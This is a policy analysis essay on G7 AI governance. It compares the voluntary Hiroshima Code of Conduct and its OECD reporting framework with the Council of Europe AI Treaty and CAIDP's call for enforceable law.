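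In *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, Kirton (2026) counts 172 commitments in nine summit documents, few of them about AI itself. Ten were about children's safety online. Kirton also finds that leaders affirmed democracy and individual liberty, including human rights, four times at Evian, compared with 20 times at Kananaskis and an average of 33 at earlier summits. CAIDP's requests rely heavily on the G7's commitment to those values, so CAIDP has less to cite when leaders mention them less often.

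The leaders spent part of the final day with the heads of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Newsday (2026) reported that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, urged the G7 to cooperate on regulating advanced AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum to set guardrails. The group also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The suspension of Anthropic's models had just made the other members' worries about depending on the United States more urgent. Such a scheme would address those worries, but not CAIDP's concern about how governments use AI on their own citizens.

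Rotenberg does not appear to have commented publicly on the Evian outcome. A year earlier, he and Hickok had argued that voluntary commitments need to be backed by law. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* made a similar argument about Evian, urging governments to accept the companies' proposal for common standards and give those standards legal force.

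## The voluntary code, and CAIDP's case for binding law

The Code of Conduct asks developers of advanced AI to take eleven actions. Two legal scholars in Japan, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, sort them into three groups:

| Group | Actions, numbered as in the Code |
|---|---|
| Risk management and governance | Test systems and reduce risks throughout their life (1); watch for weaknesses and misuse after release (2); publish policies on governance and risk (5); invest in security (6); help users recognise AI-generated content (7); check data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property (11) |
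| Stakeholder engagement | Report publicly on what systems can and can't do (3); share information about risks and incidents with industry, governments, academia and the public (4) |
| Ethical and societal considerations | Prioritise research on safety and social risks (8); build AI for problems such as climate change, health and education (9); help to develop and use international technical standards (10) |

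Some of the Code's actions involve concrete practices. A developer can "red-team" its system (attack it deliberately to find faults) under the first action, pay outsiders who report weaknesses under the second, and add a watermark under the seventh, which is a signal that identifies an image or text as AI-generated. But two developers could both claim to follow the Code after very different amounts of testing. Habuka and Socol de la Osa support the Code but think its "lack of specificity" limits its practical use.

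The Code is also unclear about which developers it is for. The G7 applies it to "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products are built on) and generative AI, but gives no test for what counts as advanced.

### How companies report

In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, asked the OECD for tools to monitor how organisations apply the Code. The result was the Reporting Framework, which opened on 7 February 2025. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the procedure:

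1. An organisation in an eligible country commits to the Code and answers every question on the form. It attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge.
2. The OECD checks that the organisation is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work. It may ask for further information that it does not publish.
3. The OECD publishes the answers in full and lists the organisation, with its logo, under the "HAIP Brand".
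4. The organisation reports again within 12 months.

The OECD secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", so it would probably learn of a false answer from a journalist, a regulator or an employee. A listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The only penalty is removal from the list, which doesn't affect developers that never report. An organisation risks removal if it stops reporting, ignores a request for more information, knowingly gives false information or acts inconsistently with its report.

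The questions cover seven themes: identifying risks, managing them and keeping systems secure, transparency, internal governance and incidents, labelling AI content, research, and wider human interests. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* examines 31 reports from 2026 and finds that 26 of the organisations build or use AI agents. Of those 26, 20 describe specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and eight assess the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can access. A customer choosing a supplier could learn from this which companies had thought about agents, but would still have to rely on each company's own account of what it does.

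### Who has reported

The OECD tested the form between July and September 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries. The first public reports followed on 22 April 2025. CAIDP counts 17 organisations in that first group, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and a preparatory school. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, puts the April total at 19. There were 25 reports by the end of 2025, and CAIDP still counted 25 on 4 May 2026.

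These early reports were hard to compare. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2025 submissions, including a 10-page report from ABEJA, a Japanese company, and a 23-page report from Amazon. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'*, Hersey (2025) attributes the wide variation partly to the form's lack of structure.

The OECD launched a revised version on 28 May 2026, alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. It combines tick-box answers with written explanations, so a reader can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each applies it. It also asks about AI agents and separates companies that develop models from those that build applications or use them. The OECD wanted to make reporting easier, especially for small firms. The revision did not change the Code's eleven actions.

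By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form, according to the OECD (2026). They included OpenAI, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Anthropic and Google, which had both reported in 2025, were not among them. The newest count, in the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (23 November 2026), is 31 reports submitted between June and September. Even if all 31 came from organisations that had pledged, about 20 others had not yet reported. They can still report at any time, and the OECD will use reports received by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

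Participation has therefore grown, but the number of reports is a poor measure of the Code's reach. The G7 wrote the Code with companies that train the most powerful models in mind, but a report from a transport operator adds just as much to the total.

### CAIDP's verdict

Rotenberg is not known to have commented publicly on the Code in October or November 2023, when it was new. His earliest known judgement of it is in the statement he and Hickok signed on 2 June 2025, a few weeks after the first company reports appeared.

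They wrote that the Hiroshima AI Process had "marked critical progress in shaping international standards" and called the reports "a meaningful step" towards public accountability for how companies govern AI internally. But they said voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights", and urged the G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable laws that protect safety and rights.

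This argument holds even if every developer follows the Code conscientiously. A person refused a job by an AI system would still not know whether she had a right to an explanation, and the employer would not know whether it had to give one. A law could settle both questions, which a report describing one company's decisions could not.

The statement is less clear about which parts of the Code should become law. A legislature could require developers to report serious incidents or keep their models secure, because a regulator can check whether they have. The regulator would have much more trouble enforcing the ninth action, on building AI for problems such as climate change. A workable law would probably take a few of the eleven actions and define them far more precisely.

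The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had made a similar case before the Code existed, finding in a 2020 resolution that non-binding instruments and self-regulation had "proven so far not sufficient" to protect human rights. CAIDP quotes the resolution on its AI Treaty page, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

### A seat beside the companies

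CAIDP takes part in the Hiroshima Process, though it wants governments to go further. In its June 2025 statement, it said it had recently been designated "one of the first civil society members" of the Friends Group. That group consists of countries and regions, 66 of them by March 2026. Organisations belong to the separate Partners' Community, which began in February 2025 with 16 members and had 38 by March 2026.

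Japan's communications ministry announced on 29 October 2025 that ten organisations had joined the Partners' Community, including CAIDP, Anthropic, Adobe and the World Economic Forum. CAIDP, which now calls itself a member of the "Friends Group Partners' Community", was probably using "Friends Group" loosely for the wider arrangement. That would explain the name, but not the gap of almost five months between its statement and Japan's announcement.

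Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are also members, so CAIDP shares membership with several of the companies whose promises it considers insufficient. Membership may help it learn how companies use the Code and argue for changes. It also lets governments and companies point to civil society's involvement when they defend the voluntary approach. CAIDP still criticised that approach in June 2025, calling for enforceable law in the same statement that announced its designation.

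### What the AI Treaty requires

The first recommendation in that statement was to ratify the AI Treaty. Rotenberg's 2025 commentary describes the treaty as a legal framework that covers AI systems from design to decommissioning. States that join must adopt measures on transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. They must also assess and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

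Article 14, on remedies, requires each state to ensure that the use of AI systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented. People affected must be able to get enough information to contest a decision. They must also be able to complain to an authority with the power to act. Article 26 requires each state's independent oversight body to have the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Each state must submit its first report to the conference of the parties within two years of joining.

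The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. The Council of Europe justified this choice by citing differences between legal systems. The same company could therefore face detailed duties in one country and much looser ones in another.

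National security is a larger gap. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

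Rotenberg's commentary describes these exceptions without criticising them. Civil society groups had opposed the security exception during the negotiations. In September 2023 they warned that it could help authoritarian governments, and asked the negotiators either to leave national security out or to treat it only as a ground for lawful, necessary and proportionate limits on rights. By then they had little access to the drafting. Rotenberg sat on the committee responsible for the treaty, but CAIDP and three other organisations had protested in January 2023 against their exclusion from the drafting group.

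The final treaty also falls short of CAIDP's other requests to the G7. Rotenberg writes that it "recognizes the need to prohibit certain AI systems", but Article 16 requires each state only to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that sees nothing wrong with its own social scoring system could carry out the assessment and keep the system. Governments often justify mass surveillance, another of CAIDP's red lines, on security grounds, where the treaty need not apply. The treaty also contains no termination obligation. A G7 country could therefore ratify it without meeting most of CAIDP's requests.

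### One decision under the Code and the treaty

Suppose a city uses an AI system to look for benefit fraud. The system wrongly flags a disabled man, and the city stops his payments. The system's developer follows the Code and has published a report with the OECD.

The report may explain how the company tests for bias, which could help the man's lawyer. It will not explain why the system flagged him, and the Code gives him no right to find out. The Code's actions are for developers, not for customers like the city. If he could show that the company's report was false, the OECD could remove the company from its list, but his payments would not resume. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that voluntary codes can influence decisions about liability, so a judge might use this one to decide whether the company had been careless, but only if a national law let the man sue.

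Now suppose the treaty is in force and his country has ratified it. Because the city is a public authority, the country must have measures that let him get enough information to challenge the decision and let him complain to a competent authority. But the treaty requires these remedies only as far as the country's international obligations demand them, and in a way consistent with its legal system. If the country had failed to pass the necessary laws, he would have no treaty court to turn to, though other parties to the treaty could raise the failure at their conference.

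His position would change if a private bank had used the system to refuse him a loan. In Norway, which has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, he could expect protection similar to what he would have against the city. In Ukraine, which has chosen "other appropriate measures", his protection would depend on what those measures were. If an intelligence agency had used AI to put him on a watch list, his country might not have to apply the treaty at all.

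The treaty is therefore better for him in the city's case and possibly in the bank's. The Code is more useful earlier in a system's life, because developers who follow it look for dangers before release, when the treaty mostly does not apply. Replacing the Code with the treaty would lose that benefit, which is a reason to have both.

### Where the treaty stands

Rotenberg could not yet rely on the treaty anywhere. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it had 21 signatories on 23 October 2026 and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. Rotenberg's figure of 37 signatories for January 2025 included all 27 EU states, although the EU had signed for them as a single party. By his method, the total would now be 47.

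The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from countries that are. The treaty can take effect no sooner than three months after the last of the four. Even if that ratification came in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until April 2027.

Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed the treaty, but none of the seven G7 countries has ratified it in its own right. Rotenberg expected American support to influence other countries outside Europe, and cited praise for the treaty from the Biden administration's State Department. The United States has since used its G20 presidency to discourage new bodies for overseeing AI, which makes early American ratification unlikely.

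### The case for voluntary standards

The treaty's slow progress is a good argument for the Code. Work on the treaty began in 2019, and seven years later the treaty still binds no one. The G7 produced the Code in about five months, and the OECD revised the reporting form less than 16 months after launching it. Every party to the treaty would have to accept an amendment. AI capabilities can change greatly within a year, so a standard that is easy to update is valuable even if companies are free to ignore it.

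Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue instead that the Code can help countries write compatible laws. G7 countries regulate AI differently, so a company that operates in all of them may have to satisfy several sets of rules. If each country's laws referred to the Code or copied parts of it, the rules would have more in common. Japan had already put the Hiroshima principles into its guidelines for business. Habuka and Socol de la Osa don't regard voluntary standards as a permanent substitute for law, and they want the G7 to add redress for people harmed by AI and guidance on governments' own use of it. Both additions would bring the Code closer to what CAIDP wants.

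Their approach to making laws compatible works only if governments pass laws. They expected Canada's AI bill and President Biden's executive order on AI to provide opportunities to use the Code. By the time their article appeared in February 2025, the bill had lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, and President Trump had revoked the order.

The evidence from Europe is more encouraging, though the law there seems mainly to influence voluntary reporting rather than the reverse. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared the revised form with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions concern requirements that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions (a little under half of the whole form) align strongly or partly with the rules. A company that has prepared evidence for European regulators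 can reuse it in its report. Hersey also found that companies emphasised EU legislation in their reports as an influence on how they govern AI. This supports CAIDP's view that binding rules change what companies do. It also shows that the voluntary form can inform countries without such rules about those changes.

A voluntary code can also serve as a stopgap until regulation is ready. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) came close to this view, describing the Code as an international complement to the binding AI Act that the EU was then finalising. That description was fair for the EU, which had proposed its law two years before the Code and later adopted it. But a government with no plans to legislate could call the Code a stopgap indefinitely. A deadline for replacing the Code's most important actions with legal requirements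 would make that harder.

Brookings proposed a way to make standards binding without waiting for a treaty. At the Evian summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an American-led standards body that would work with other democracies. Brookings argued that the G7 should accept the offer, provided that governments and civil society help set the standards and companies are not free to ignore them. It cited the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to combat money laundering. The task force's standards are not a treaty, but a country that fails to meet them risks being blacklisted, which damages its access to financial markets. Brookings also pointed to the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold, which national regulators enforce.

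These precedents weaken the argument that a treaty is the only serious alternative to the Code. They are compatible with Hickok and Rotenberg's 2025 call for "enforceable policies", which can come from national regulators as well as from treaties. But banking regulators already had legal powers over banks when Basel III arrived, and many countries have no equivalent regulator for AI. Brookings was also mainly concerned with competition, and measures such as giving outside developers access to computing power would do little for the man who lost his benefits. Its proposal to audit companies' conduct is closer to CAIDP's concerns, since an auditor could check the kind of answers that the OECD now publishes unverified.
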